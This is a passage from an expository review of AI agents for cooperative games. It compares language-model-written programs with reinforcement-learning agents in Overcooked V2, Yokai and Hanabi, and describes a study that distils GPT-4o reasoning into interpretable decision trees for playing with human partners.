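In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, a game about grouping hidden cards by colour, the programs beat the earlier methods in cross-play without using a neural network. The table compares average scores for partners from separate runs.

| Game setting | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra's programs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, show the recipe by cooking, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
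| Overcooked V2, show the recipe by cooking, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Overcooked V2, recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, recipe button, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Overcooked V2, learn signals during play, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Overcooked V2, learn signals during play, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
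| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

Some models might have seen solutions to these games during training. Both Claude models that Chirra and colleagues questioned could name all six Overcooked V2 kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and no model could draw one exactly. GPT-6 Astra's programs also had good cross-play scores in two new kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed, and memory of published solutions cannot explain those scores. In Block Grid, IPPO agents averaged 90 points in self-play but 31 in cross-play with agents from other runs, while the programs averaged 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play. In Pipeline Cook, IPPO agents averaged 80 in self-play and 36 in cross-play, while the programs averaged 81 and 77.

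Reinforcement learning could still help in Block Grid, where the networks scored 16 points more than the programs in self-play but used a strategy that strangers could not follow. A hybrid might recover some of those points while remaining compatible with the programs. In Pipeline Cook, the programs already match the networks in self-play, so a hybrid has less room to improve. Chirra and colleagues trained hybrids only in Hanabi, so neither prediction has been tested.

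Adding reinforcement learning clearly helps in two-player Hanabi, where hybrids score 2.75 points more than GPT-6 Astra's programs in self-play, 3.88 more with the human proxies and 1.99 more with the bot. In four-player games with the bot, the hybrid and the program score about the same. In five-player games with the bot, the program scores higher, so the network isn't needed there.

A program is also easier to inspect and correct than a neural network. In the 11 game settings that Chirra and colleagues analysed, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 182 lines. If one interprets a hint incorrectly, a programmer can look for the rule responsible and fix it. Training a hybrid turns those rules into network weights, where a mistake is much harder to find.

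### Policy trees distilled from a language model

A weaker language model can also write a program that works, if the program is simpler. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, used GPT-4o to write decision trees, which are sets of nested "if" rules, for the original Overcooked game. One tree predicts what the partner will do next, and a second uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if the partner is about to deliver a finished soup, the agent can prepare onions for the next pot.

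The model first writes the trees and converts them into Python. The program then plays test games with a partner, and the model receives a written record of the games. The model identifies a rule that caused trouble and proposes a change. The method keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the best one so far. In one kitchen, the first version always fetched a dish when soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. Ten rounds of revision, which included a fix for this rule, raised the average score from 160.0 to 186.7.

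Zhang and colleagues tested the trees with six kinds of AI partner in five kitchens, always leaving out the partner used for revision. The trees had the best average in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and player position. They also reduced decision time by 97% compared with two methods that call a language model during play.

The trees did worse in a kitchen where the players must pass every ingredient across a counter. Zhang and colleagues explain that a tree can learn one partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and then fail to match another's. A readable program, like a neural network, can therefore become tied to a private convention. The Hanabi study addresses this problem with self-play tests and an explicit goal of working with strangers, which is a different approach from revising a program with a single partner.

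Zhang and colleagues also had 20 volunteers play with the trees. The full version had the highest average in all five kitchens, ahead of a version that predicted its partner's behaviour but ignored the prediction when choosing an action, and a version that made no prediction. With AI partners, the version that ignored its prediction did better than the full version in six of ten cases. Predicting the partner may help more with people than with agents whose behaviour is harder to anticipate.

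A tree could also serve as an anchor in the same way as a Hanabi program, since it gives one action for each situation. The volunteers' games suggest a test in which people play with the program, with a network anchored to it and with an unanchored network. In Hanabi, letting only some participants read the Level 1 conventions beforehand would separate the benefit of a shared agreement from that of a stronger partner.
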